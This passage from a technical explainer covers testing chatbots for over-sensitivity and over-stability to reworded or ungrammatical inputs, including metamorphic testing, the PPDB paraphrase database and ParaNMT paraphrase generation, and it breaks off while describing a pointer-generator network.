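# Testing chatbots with paraphrased and ungrammatical inputs

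## What a rewording test asks of a chatbot

A rewording test checks whether a chatbot, a program that replies to messages in ordinary language, gives the same answer when a question is reworded or contains a grammar mistake that wouldn't confuse any reader. Testers get these inputs from databases that pair words and phrases with paraphrases, from models that rewrite whole sentences, and from lists of mistakes people made in real writing. The test works the same way whichever source they use.

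Suppose a hotel lets guests cancel for free until 48 hours before arrival, but charges €20 to move a booking to other dates. A guest asks the hotel's chatbot, "Can I cancel my booking without a fee?" The correct reply is yes, until 48 hours before arrival. A second guest writes, "Is it possible to call off my reservation free of charge?" and should get the same information. So should a guest who writes, "Can I cancelling my booking without fee?", since nobody at the front desk would misunderstand it. But the correct reply to "Can I change my booking without a fee?" is no, it costs €20. Shared wording is a poor guide to which questions should get the same answer. The question about changing a booking shares seven of its eight words with the original, while the second guest's question shares only "my".

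The original question is the *seed*. A *variant* is a version of the seed that the tester makes by paraphrasing it or inserting an error. A *valid variant* has the same correct reply as the seed. The "call off" and "cancelling" questions are valid variants. The question about changing is not, although paraphrasing software might well produce it as a paraphrase of the seed.

*Over-sensitivity* means changing the reply when the meaning of the input has not changed, as when the chatbot tells the "call off" guest that reservations are non-refundable. *Over-stability* means keeping the reply when the meaning has changed, as when the chatbot tells the guest who wants new dates that this is free until 48 hours before arrival. Let f(x) be the chatbot's reply to input x, c(x) the correct reply, and x′ the altered input. Over-sensitivity is then c(x′) = c(x) with f(x′) ≠ f(x), and over-stability is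 c(x′) ≠ c(x) with f(x′) = f(x). *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) defines the two faults in much this way for image classifiers, and adds the condition that the classifier was right about the original input. Without that condition, a chatbot that got the original wrong and the altered input right would be marked down for its correct reply.

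The equals sign means that the replies give the same information, even if their wording differs. For example, a good reply to "Do I have to pay to cancel my booking?" starts with "no", while the reply to the seed starts with "yes", but the two agree completely.

### Why the test needs inputs with a changed meaning

A chatbot that replies "Please see our terms and conditions" to every message would pass any test of over-sensitivity, because its reply never changes, but it would be useless. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) found a less extreme case, a dialogue system that did just as well when random words replaced everything in a message except the names of things.

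In a neighbouring field, *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses two measures to test models that score how well a caption fits a picture. The first is the average change in score when the caption is paraphrased, which should be close to zero. The second is the share of cases in which the true caption scores higher than one with the wrong object, colour or number; guessing would give about 0.5. A model that gave every caption the same score would get a perfect 0 on the first measure and rank top in a table that reported only that measure. It would get the worst possible 0 on the second, because no true caption would ever score higher than a false one.

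If the question about changing the booking slips in among the paraphrases by accident, the tester has to throw it out, because the test would penalize a chatbot for correctly changing its reply. The same question is a good test of over-stability when the tester includes it on purpose and expects a different reply.

Plenty of evidence shows that over-stability is a real fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a language model trained to spot duplicate questions. The model wrongly labelled pairs such as "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" as duplicates 78% of the time. The systems tested on *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset with a separate set of questions for each fault, also lost more accuracy on the over-stability questions than on the over-sensitivity ones.

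Larger models have the fault too, particularly when the original puzzle is famous. In one well-known puzzle, Linda is a former student activist, and the reader must say whether she is more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is bank teller, because two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and shortens the second option to being active in the feminist movement. The second option is now right, so a model that repeats the textbook solution gets it wrong. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 such variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that models which solved the originals almost perfectly often gave the stock solution to variants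 it no longer fitted.

Fixing one fault can also make the other worse. Tramèr and colleagues showed this for programs that read handwritten digits. The developers of one such program had proved that, on 87% of test images, it would still give the right digit after any alteration up to a fixed size. Tramèr and colleagues then made alterations within that size that led people to read a different digit. The program agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered automatically and on 12% of those altered by hand. The trouble came from measuring the size of an alteration in pixels, which is not how people tell a 3 from a 5. Counting shared words has the same weakness, as the hotel questions show, so a chatbot trained to ignore small changes of wording would probably ignore some that change the meaning. The digit experiments do not establish this for text, but they are a good reason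 to test for both faults.

### Two notions of the same meaning

So far "the same meaning" has covered two ideas. The first is equivalence between the sentences themselves, which linguists call truth-conditional equivalence. Two statements are equivalent if there is no situation in which one is true and the other false, and two questions are equivalent if whatever answers one also answers the other. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea when it swaps synonyms into exam questions or rearranges the sentences. The second is equivalence for the task, where two inputs count as the same if they have the same correct reply. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses this idea when it calls an altered test item valid if a human would judge the stated answer to be correct.

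The two notions usually agree, but not always. Suppose the hotel drops its €20 charge and lets guests change a booking on the same terms as they cancel one. "Can I cancel my booking without a fee?" and "Can I change my booking without a fee?" still mean different things, but the correct reply to both is now yes, until 48 hours before arrival. On the task notion, the second question has become a valid variant of the first, though only the hotel's terms have changed. Ribeiro and colleagues give a real example of the same kind. They took a tweet hoping that an airline would be the first to fly to Cuba and changed "Cuba" to "Canada". This should make no difference to a program that only labels tweets as positive or negative, but a chatbot that sells tickets needs to distinguish the two destinations.

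It is harder to spot when a rewording subtly changes the meaning. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, point out that "tallest building" and "highest building" are interchangeable in a question, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise the score that a sentiment program ought to give. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, software used by Kostić and colleagues changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Each word is a fair synonym, but the new phrase is no longer the name of a theory. A model that fails the new version may be over-sensitive to wording, or it may have lost a clue that a human student would also have needed.

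The labels for the two faults also depend on which notion is used. Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence about a made-up player in a made-up "Champ Bowl" to a paragraph about American football. The correct answer stayed the same, so on the task notion the longer paragraph is a valid variant, and a system that switches to the made-up player has changed its reply when it should not have. Jia and Liang nevertheless call the weakness overstability, because they are looking at single sentences and the system failed to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which sense each paper uses.

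The term "valid variant" follows the task notion, because a hotel cares whether its guests get the right information. Validity therefore depends on what the chatbot is for, and a set of variants that suits one hotel may not suit the next. If the hotel also runs a restaurant, "reservation" might suggest a table where "booking" suggested a room. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) catches such cases by defining an alteration as meaning-preserving if it leaves the possible readings of the input about as likely as before. The paper treats this as a property of the alteration and not of the model under test, so the tester should decide whether a variant is valid without looking at the chatbot's reply.

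### Comparing replies without an answer key

A rewording test can reveal a chatbot's errors without an answer key. If two questions call for the same reply and the chatbot's replies conflict, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct reply. This is useful because writing an answer key for thousands of questions is slow and expensive, and people may disagree about what belongs in it when the questions are open-ended. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides if an output is right.

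The idea is older than chatbots. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed it for ordinary software. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network. On a large network nobody can easily check that the route really is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester swaps the two ends, runs the program again and compares. Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It has the form "if the inputs are related in this way, the outputs must be related in that way", and for a rewording test it reads:

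x′ is a valid variant of x ⇒ f(x′) = f(x), in the sense of the same information.

Researchers were slow to apply the method to language. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 to mid-2024 and found no paper before 2018 that spelled out such relations for programs that process language. They found 44 papers from 2018 on, which together contained 191 relations, most commonly that the output should stay the same. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the typical example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the sentiment a program finds in a text.

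In language processing, the best-known version is CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020. In its *invariance test*, the tester changes the input in a way that should not matter and expects the same output. In its *directional expectation test*, the output should either change in a specified direction or stay the same. For example, adding "You are lame." to a complaint about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs an answer key. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed only the place names in tweets, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the cases.

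Cho and colleagues measured how many errors a test misses when it compares replies without using an answer key. They ran about 560,000 comparisons on three language models, now several generations old, using questions that did have a key. In question answering, the task closest to a chatbot's, the reply to the seed was wrong by the key in about 24% of cases. The comparison missed 21 of those 24 percentage points, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the altered input. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of correctness. In about 9% of cases, the reply to the seed was correct by the key but the comparison failed, which suggests that something went wrong with the altered input that a key covering only the seeds could not detect.

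A mismatch also does not show which of the two replies is wrong, or even that either is. Cho and colleagues checked a sample of mismatches by hand, across all their tasks, and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was a bad alteration, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". They suggest using comparisons to pick out suspicious questions and then writing an answer key for those alone. That saves a lot of labour but misses questions the chatbot gets wrong in the same way both times, so a small key for a random sample of seeds is probably worth the effort. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends a more modest use, which is to repeat the same comparisons whenever the model or its instructions change and watch whether the failure rate drifts. A steady level of false alarms does little harm there.

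### Tools and order of work

Several tools recur in this work. A *parallel corpus* is a collection of texts in two languages that pairs each sentence with its translation. *Machine translation*, or translation by software, can turn the foreign half of a parallel corpus back into English, which gives a second English wording of every sentence. A *grammar-correction corpus* stores text before and after an editor or teacher corrected it, so testers can start from a correct sentence and find a mistake that someone really made.

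A *word embedding* is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Software computes it from the contexts in which the word occurs, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. A *sentence embedding* does the same for a whole sentence, in the simplest case by averaging the embeddings of its words. To compare two embeddings u and v, testers usually take their *cosine similarity*,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

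which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. It is quick and cheap, but "cancel" and "change" turn up in much the same contexts, so a high score does not prove that a variant is valid. There is a general reason not to expect too much of any such score. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure which always put inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different ones would be as hard to build as a program that does the whole task perfectly. Anyone who had the measure could label a new input by looking up its nearest neighbour.

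The work itself runs in five steps:

1. Make the inputs: collect seeds that guests might really send, and produce several variants of each, along with some inputs whose meaning is different on purpose.
2. Check them: discard every variant to which the correct reply is no longer the same, and confirm that the deliberately changed inputs do call for a different one.
3. Run the test: send everything to the chatbot under the same conditions, and send some inputs twice, because many chatbots vary their replies even to an identical message.
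4. Score the replies: decide for each pair whether the two replies give the same information and, where there is a key, whether each is correct.
5. Interpret the result: work out how much of the disagreement comes from the rewording, and how much from invalid variants that got past the check or from replies that would have varied anyway.

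## Replacing words and phrases from a paraphrase database

The simplest way to make a variant is to replace one word or short phrase and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. For example, "Can I cancel my booking without a fee?" becomes "Can I cancel my reservation without a fee?" Doing this for thousands of seeds requires a very long list of interchangeable words, such as the Paraphrase Database (PPDB). Software compiled PPDB from translated texts and nobody checked each pair, which is why it is so large and why it has most of its faults.

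### Finding paraphrases through translations

PPDB uses pivoting, a method Bannard and Callison-Burch proposed in 2005. If two English phrases are translated by the same foreign phrase, they probably mean the same thing. Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013) applied this idea on a large scale in *PPDB*. They ran alignment software on parallel corpora to match the words in each English sentence with those in its translation. The software linked "thrown into jail" to *festgenommen* in one German-English sentence pair and "imprisoned" to the same German word in another, so the two English phrases went into the database as a pair. The same search also produced "arrested", "detained", "locked up" and "taken into custody", along with some clear errors.

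Each pair gets a probability. Let e1 be the original phrase, e2 the candidate paraphrase and f a foreign phrase. Then

p(e2|e1) ≈ Σ_f p(e2|f) p(f|e1),

where p(f|e1) is how often e1 corresponds to f in the corpus, and p(e2|f) is how often f corresponds to e2. The sum runs over every foreign phrase that the two share.

Here is the calculation for "booking", with made-up figures and only two German translations.

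| German word | Share of "booking" | Back to "booking" | Back to "reservation" | Back to "entry" | Back to "confirmation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buchung* | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| *Reservierung* | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

"Reservation" scores 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.50, which is appropriately high. "Entry" scores 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 because *Buchung* can also mean an entry in a ledger. The formula can't exclude this meaning because p(e2|f) doesn't depend on the original English phrase. "Confirmation" scores 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 because the software wrongly aligned it with *Buchung* in a few sentences about confirming a booking. A minimum score of 0.05 would remove "confirmation" but not "entry".

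*PPDB 2.0* (Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the first release of the database, the top-ranked paraphrase of "berries" was "embayments", and "racks" came third. This is probably because the French word *baie* can mean a berry, a bay or an equipment rack.

Using many languages helps, since few share the same ambiguity. If half of the translations of "booking" were French, where *réservation* never means a ledger entry, the score of "entry" would fall from 0.12 to 0.06. Ganitkevitch and colleagues used 22 languages and summed the evidence from all of them as if they were one language. Their corpora contained 106 million sentence pairs and more than 2 billion English words. The English database had about 221 million entries, of which 52 million pair an expression with itself. Most of the rest are single words, phrases and patterns such as "the X of the Ys" for "the Ys'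 X".

Pivoting tends to distinguish "cancel" from "change" because a German translator would normally write *stornieren* for the first and *ändern* for the second. Word embeddings are bad at this. Ganitkevitch and colleagues describe the same problem in DIRT, an earlier collection that relied on shared contexts. For "thrown into prison", DIRT gave good paraphrases such as "jailed", but also "interrogated" and "ordered the execution of".

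### Scores, packs and labels in the second release

The first release ranked its pairs by a formula with hand-chosen weights. For the second, Pavlick and colleagues sampled 26,455 pairs and had five people rate each one from 1 (completely different) to 5 (all of the meaning kept and nothing added). They then fitted a ridge regression to these ratings. This model is a weighted sum of features, with the weights kept small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It used the 33 scores from the first release and 176 new features, including the cosine similarity of the two phrases' embeddings, for a total of 209.

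On phrases that the regression had not seen, its score had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.71 with the average human rating, compared with 0.41 for the old formula and 0.46 for cosine similarity between standard word embeddings. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. There was probably not much room left for improvement, because people don't agree perfectly either. According to the supplement to *PPDB 2.0*, the average correlation between one rater and the mean of the other four was 0.65.

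According to the supplement, the raters saw each pair out of context and were told to judge only meaning and ignore grammar. A high score therefore does not show that a replacement will fit a particular sentence, or even that the result will be grammatical.

Pairs with middling ratings are also less similar in meaning than a tester would want. The examples of pairs rated 3 include "telescope" and "binoculars", and those rated 4 include "prepare" and "create". A shop's chatbot would be right to treat a question about binoculars differently from one about telescopes.

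Most paraphrases in the database are worse than that. Pavlick and colleagues drew 100 phrases at random from Wikipedia and had people rate every paraphrase PPDB listed for each phrase. Only 16% of the judgments reached 3, 4% reached 4 and 1% reached 4.5. A tester who picked replacements at random from the full lists would therefore get very few usable ones.

The good pairs do tend to rank near the top, though. Suppose a phrase scores 1 if its top-ranked paraphrase is good, 1/2 if the first good one is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. When only paraphrases rated 4 or more count as good, the 100 phrases averaged 0.80 with the new ranking and 0.34 with a random order. This is why it helps to use only a small part of the database. PPDB comes in six packs, from S to XXXL. The S pack has only the highest-scoring pairs, and each larger pack adds lower-scoring ones, down to the many weak pairs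 that made the Wikipedia figures so low.

*From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back* (Wieting, Bansal and colleagues, 2015) reports ratings for the range in between. Five people rated each of 3,000 phrase pairs taken from the first 10 million in the XXL pack of the first release. About 37% of the pairs averaged 4 or more, and 28% averaged below 3. The sample excluded pairs with a large overlap in wording, such as "my dad had" and "my father had". Many of those are easy and correct, so the true share of good pairs in that range may be higher. None of these figures is for the S pack alone, which is probably better than all of them suggest, but it would be worth rating a sample before relying on it.

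The second release also gives each pair a predicted entailment label. One phrase entails another if whatever fits the first must also fit the second, so "strawberry" entails "berry". The labels distinguish equivalent phrases, which entail each other, from pairs where the entailment runs only one way. Other labels mark pairs that only share a topic, are unrelated, or exclude each other. Many pairs also have scores for how formal and complex each phrase is.

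### Making the variants

With the database in hand, a tester can proceed as follows.

1. Start with the S pack. It costs less coverage than one might expect. Ganitkevitch and colleagues looked up the verbs of a hand-annotated corpus and found up to 52% of the different verbs, but these made up 97.5% of all verb occurrences, and the rates held when they kept only high-precision pairs. A tester who still runs short can move up to the next pack without losing anything, since it contains the smaller one.

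2. Match the longest phrase first. In "I need to call off my stay", the software should look up "call off" before it looks up "call", or the guest may end up wanting to "phone off" a stay.

3. Keep only replacements with the same part of speech. PPDB stores a grammatical category with every pair, so the paraphrases of the noun "book" are separate from those of the verb. The tester needs a tagger, a program that labels each word of the seed as a noun, a verb and so on, and the tagger will make some mistakes of its own on short, careless messages.

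4. Match the inflection. The tester can discard every pair in which the two sides differ in number or tense. The alternative is to look up the dictionary form and then give the replacement the ending that the original had, which saves more pairs but needs another piece of software. Either way, "a" may have to become "an".

5. Keep only pairs labelled as equivalent. This throws away a lot, but a one-way pair can change the correct reply. The pairs labelled as excluding each other are worth setting aside, because they may provide inputs for the over-stability half of the test.

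6. Make one replacement per variant. If the chatbot then changes its reply, the tester knows which word was responsible. A seed with three replaceable words and two options for each still gives six variants.

7. Protect names, numbers and technical terms by listing everything that the software must not touch. Numbers belong on the list because PPDB contains the pair 8,600 and 11,600, to which raters gave about 2. For a hotel the list would also include room types, "half board" and the name of the restaurant.

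### What happened to "package" and "install"

Niu and Bansal took some of these precautions in 2018. Their seeds came from chat logs in which people help each other with Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. They used only the small pack of PPDB 2.0, because its pairs were the most reliable. They also accepted a replacement only if it was in the dialogue system's vocabulary. The system would have received any other word as a generic "unknown" marker, so the test would have measured gaps in the vocabulary instead of sensitivity to wording. Current chatbots break rare words into smaller pieces, so tests of them don't need this rule.

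Niu and Bansal set limits on two of their other alterations, such as one swap of neighbouring words for every four words. They describe no limit for paraphrases and no filter for inflection or entailment. They released the altered test set with their code, and the two examples in their paper are a good reason to check the variants before reusing it.

In the first, a user is told that with an HDMI cable "the display should be set properly", except perhaps for some settings, and asks, "which package do i have to install for that ?" In the variant, "the displaying ought to be set correctly", and the question is "which packets do i have to installs for that ?" In the second example, "wine should install winetricks automatically" becomes "wine ought installs winetricks automatically". (Wine is a program that runs Windows software on Linux.)

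| Original | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| properly | correctly | good |
| perhaps | maybe | good |
| okay | ok | good |
| should | ought to | good |
| settings | setting | acceptable after "any" |
| display | displaying | a verb form in place of a noun |
| package | packets | wrong technical term, and plural |
| install (twice) | installs | wrong verb form |
| should | ought | "to" is missing |

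Five of the ten replacements went wrong. Two examples are far too few to estimate the error rate, but they show what kinds of error to expect.

Replacing "package" with "packets" ignores the domain. On Linux, a package is an installable bundle of software, while a packet is a small unit of data sent over a network. The two words are close outside computing, and French uses *paquet* for both, so pivoting would probably pair them. The plural is a separate mistake. An experienced Ubuntu user would probably guess what the question meant, so the variant may still be valid under the task notion of meaning, but it is not a fair example of a paraphrase.

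"Installs" is an agreement error, and pivoting makes such errors almost inevitable. Chinese was one of the languages used to build PPDB, and its verbs do not change their endings, so "install" and "installs" have the same translation. Better scores will not remove the pair, because raters who ignore grammar have good reason to give it a 5.

The replacements for "should" show why the order of matching matters. In the HDMI message, "should" became "ought to", which works, but in the message about Wine it became "ought" alone. That substitution makes almost any sentence ungrammatical, even though the pair looks fine in a list.

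Both of Niu and Bansal's Ubuntu systems did significantly worse on the paraphrased messages, but these slips obscure the reason. If a message contains a synonym, a wrong technical term and two broken verbs, a tester can't tell which of them caused the worse response. A tester who wants to study grammar mistakes should insert them on purpose, in separate variants.

### Word sense, direction and register

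Some invalid variants are grammatical, which makes them harder to catch. Many come from words with several senses. Cocos and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Clustering Paraphrases by Word Sense*, looked up the noun "bug" in PPDB and found "insect", "glitch", "microbe", "microphone" and "snitch" in a single list. Each can replace "bug" in some sentences, but most would be wrong in any given sentence. Filtering by part of speech removes "bother" and "annoy", which paraphrase the verb, but keeps all the nouns. Similarly, replacing "charge" with "bill" in a hotel guest's question, "Can I charge my car overnight?", leaves it grammatical but changes its meaning.

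The ratings do little to prevent replacements that fit the wrong sense of a word, because a rater who sees "bug" and "glitch" without a sentence will think of the sense in which they match. The problem is probably worse for common words, which tend to have the most senses and appear most often in what people type to a chatbot.

Entailment causes a different problem. The new ranking removed "embayments" as a paraphrase of "berries", but its top four paraphrases are now "strawberries", "raspberries", "blueberries" and "blackberries", followed by "fruits" and "fruit". None of these is equivalent to "berries", because the first four are narrower and the last two are broader.

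Suppose the hotel's only dessert is a raspberry tart. If a guest with an allergy asks, "Is there a dessert without berries?", the correct reply is no. If the software replaces "berries" with "strawberries", the correct reply becomes yes. Using a more general word can also change the answer. "Do you serve strawberries at breakfast?" may call for a no where "Do you serve fruit at breakfast?" calls for a yes. Whether a one-way replacement does harm depends on the sentence and the facts, and software that works from a word list takes neither into account. Removing only the pairs labelled as unrelated would leave all six of these replacements in place.

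Register, the level of formality, is a milder problem. PPDB's sources include European Parliament debates, United Nations documents, European Union law and newspaper text. They also include film subtitles, but only from French. Replacements may therefore sound stiff in a chat window. For example, PPDB lists "the finalization" and "the expiration" as paraphrases of "the end", but few guests would use either to ask when happy hour ends. A stiff variant can still be valid, but it tells a tester little about how the chatbot will handle real customers' questions. Where PPDB has formality scores, a tester can use them to discard any replacement that is much more formal than the original.

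### How errors accumulate

If each replacement is valid with probability v and errors are independent, a sentence with k replacements is valid with probability v^k. At v = 0.9, this gives 81% for two replacements, 73% for three, 59% for five and 48% for seven, the number in the HDMI message. To keep 90% of sentences valid with five replacements, each replacement would have to be valid about 98% of the time, which is a high rate to expect from a database whose makers never checked the pairs individually.

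The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is only approximately true. Errors often cluster in the same messages, for example in technical ones, where many words have special meanings, so more sentences are free of errors than the formula predicts. But small shifts in meaning can add up. A rating of 4 allows minor information to be added or lost, and three such changes in one sentence may produce a different question even if each is acceptable by itself.

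If 41% of the variants are invalid, the test will make the chatbot look much worse than it is. Making only one replacement per variant avoids most of this problem, but a one-word change is a mild test, so a chatbot that passes may still fail on questions that differ more from the original.

### Choosing a replacement that fits the sentence

PPDB ranks its paraphrases without regard to the sentence they will be used in, so the obvious remedy is to take the sentence into account. One approach starts by splitting each list of paraphrases into groups, one for each sense. *Semantic Clustering of Pivot Paraphrases* (Apidianaki, Verzeni and McCarthy, 2014) did this by linking words that share translations and cutting the weaker links. Cocos and Callison-Burch tried more advanced grouping methods on PPDB and compared the results with groups made by people.

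They used two measures, both of which run from 0 to 1. The F-score is based on whether the software grouped the right pairs of words together, and their best method scored 0.51, barely above the 2014 method's 0.50. The V-measure is based on whether each group contains a single sense and each sense stays in a single group. It rose much more, from 0.22 to 0.48. The older method had tended to lump several senses of a word together. Adding PPDB's entailment labels raised each measure by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

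Groups are useful only if the software can tell which one fits a sentence. In *Word Sense Filtering Improves Embedding-Based Lexical Substitution*, Cocos, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2017) measured how much choosing the right group could improve the ranking of paraphrases. They had two programs rank the PPDB paraphrases of particular words in sentences, for which people had already suggested substitutes. A ranking scores 1 if the substitutes that people suggested most often all come first. The two programs scored 0.528 and 0.533. Moving the words of the best-fitting sense group to the top raised the scores to 0.719 and 0.714.

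That is a big improvement, but it is an upper bound because Cocos and colleagues chose the best-fitting group by checking which one would raise the score most, which a tester with new sentences can't do. They also found that discarding low-scoring PPDB pairs before forming the groups helped with every method, and a tester can apply that finding more directly.

The second of the two programs shows why picking the sense is hard. It rates a substitute s for a word t among its neighbouring words W by

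fit(s, t, W) = (|W| cos(s, t) + Σ_{w∈W} cos(s, w)) / (2|W|),

which is the average of two things: how similar s is to the word it replaces, and how similar it is to the neighbours. Cocos and colleagues counted only the words directly next to t as neighbours. In "Can I charge my car?" and "Can I charge my card?" those are "I" and "my" both times, so the formula gives "bill" exactly the same score in the two sentences. A wider window would take in "car" and "card", though it would also take in more words that have nothing to do with the sense.

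*Vector-space models for PPDB paraphrase ranking in context* (Apidianaki, 2016) was the first paper to rank PPDB paraphrases by how well they suit a given sentence. The benefit of using context depends on the number of candidates. Cocos and colleagues report that PPDB's own score, which ignores the sentence, beat some of the context-based methods when the list of candidates was long. The main task with a long list is to remove bad paraphrases, which the score does well. Context should matter more with the small pack, from which most of the bad paraphrases have already been removed.

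A language model can also check whether a replacement fits the sentence. It estimates how probable a sequence of words is, and "have to installs" is much less probable than "have to install", so it catches the agreement errors that PPDB's scores miss. It is less reliable on meaning. "Can I change my booking without a fee?" is just as fluent with "cancel" in place of "change", and a model that fills in a blank might produce either word. It is therefore safer to take the candidates from PPDB and use the language model only to choose among them.

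Guichard, Ruane and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases*, combined several of these ideas in a chatbot test. They took synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary in which experts grouped words by sense, and informal synonyms from the Oxford thesaurus. They replaced one word per query and adjusted the new word's ending. A filter then scored each candidate in six ways, including with a language model, embedding similarity, the number of web search hits and translation of the query into French and back. They tuned the filter to let through as few bad variants as possible. On the data they used for tuning, 61% of the variants it passed were acceptable.

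It did worse on a separate sample. Four fluent English speakers judged 45 ordinary variants that had passed the filter. All four accepted 7 of them (16%), a majority accepted 12 (27%), and at least one accepted 25 (56%), despite the carefully made dictionary, correct endings, single replacement and six checks. The sample is small, and a filter built today should do better because language models have improved greatly since 2019. The disagreement among the judges is harder to fix. For the remaining work, Guichard and colleagues gave up on full automation and had people choose from the ten best candidates for each query.

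The chatbot in their test had to recognize what an airline's customers wanted. It recognized 80% of cancellation requests in a sample of new queries from real people, but only 55% of those from its own training data after one word had changed, and 26% with informal synonyms. Words such as "delete" and "invalidate" caused many of the failures, as did "nix", "scrub" and "axe" in the informal set. Guichard and colleagues admit it is debatable whether a chatbot should have to understand these as ways to cancel a flight, but they point out that non-native speakers might well use some of them.

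They then added the altered queries to the training data. The chatbot now recognized 95% of informal cancellation requests when tested on new variants, up from 36%. It did no better on ordinary queries, and slightly worse on some kinds of request. The weakness was real, but most customers seldom wrote in ways that exposed it.

Word replacement cannot produce some paraphrases, however good the list of replacements is. As Niu and Bansal note, no series of one-word swaps turns "How old are you" into "What's your age", because the two questions have different structures. These paraphrases need software that rewrites the whole sentence.

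## Rewriting whole sentences with a trained model

Software can learn to rewrite whole sentences from example pairs of sentences, but it needs millions of them, and people seldom write the same thing twice in different words. Translation can again supply the examples. Software can translate the foreign half of a parallel corpus into English and pair each result with the English sentence already there. The two sentences usually mean the same thing but can differ in structure.

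### Building ParaNMT from film subtitles

Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *PARANMT-50M*, made paraphrases by translating the Czech half of CzEng into English. CzEng contains more than 51 million Czech-English sentence pairs, many of them from film subtitles, and the translation took over 10,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The resulting corpus, ParaNMT-50M, pairs "greetings, all!" with "hello everyone!" and "it was good in spite of the taste" with "despite the flavor, it felt good".

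Wieting and Gimpel chose CzEng for its kind of text rather than its language. Earlier work on generating paraphrases had found little difference between Czech, German and French, but much larger differences between kinds of text. CzEng's sentences average 13 words, about half the length of those in the three other corpora they considered, and short sentences are easier to translate well. Its subtitles also suit a chatbot test because they consist largely of dialogue, with plenty of questions and requests. But subtitlers translate freely, and ParaNMT pairs "so, what's half an hour?" with "half an hour won't kill you". These lines may serve the same purpose in a film, but one is a question and the other a statement, so a chatbot might rightly reply to them differently.

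To find out how many pairs match, Wieting and Gimpel scored every pair by the cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings. Two experts then rated 100 pairs from each of five score ranges. A 3 meant that the sentences had the same meaning apart from unimportant details, a 2 meant that important information was missing or slightly different, and a 1 meant that the sentences were not equivalent. Only pairs rated 3 are suitable for a rewording test, since missing information can change the correct reply. The last column below is the share of 3s multiplied by the number of pairs in that range.

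| Similarity score | Pairs (millions) | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Strong pairs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 4.0 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8 | 53% | 32% | 15% | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9 | 22% | 45% | 33% | 2.28 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14.4 | 1% | 43% | 56% | 8.06 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 18.0 | 1% | 13% | 86% | 15.48 |
| All | 47.1 | 16% | 28% | 56% | 26.47 |

The total is about 26 million strong pairs, whereas Wieting and Gimpel give approximately 30 million. Sampling error could account for about 2 million of the difference. The rest may arise because the five ranges add up to only 47 million pairs, while the whole corpus has 51 million, and 56% of that would be 29 million. By either count, more than two in five pairs fall short of what a tester needs.

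A grammatical translation does not mean that the pair matches. In the lowest range, hardly any pairs matched, yet the experts found no grammatical error in 94% of the translations. Many of the mismatches there came from sentences that were already misaligned in CzEng.

The score is a better guide, but it tends to be higher for pairs with similar wording. In the top range, the two sentences shared on average 35% of their three-word sequences, compared with 17% in the range below. Wieting and Gimpel drew the 5 million pairs in ParaNMT-5M, their smaller training set, at random from the two best-scoring tenths of the corpus, and left out sentences longer than 30 words, counting punctuation marks. A paraphraser trained on this set should make fewer mistakes, but it will probably also change the wording less.

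### How a pointer-generator network writes a paraphrase

Niu and Bansal used ParaNMT-5M to train a pointer-generator network, a design that See, Liu and Manning introduced in 2017 for summarization. The network can generate a word from a fixed vocabulary or copy one from the input. Copying is essential for technical chat, which uses words such as "winetricks" that do not come up in film dialogue. Without copying, the network could not write a word missing from its vocabulary.

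The network works as follows.

1. An encoder reads the input sentence and computes a list of numbers for each word, which reflects both the word and its context.
2. A decoder writes the paraphrase one word at a time. Before each new word, it gives every input word x_i an attention weight a_i. The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the input words that matter most at that point.
3. From the weighted input and the words written so far, the decoder computes P_vocab(w), a probability for every word w in its vocabulary.
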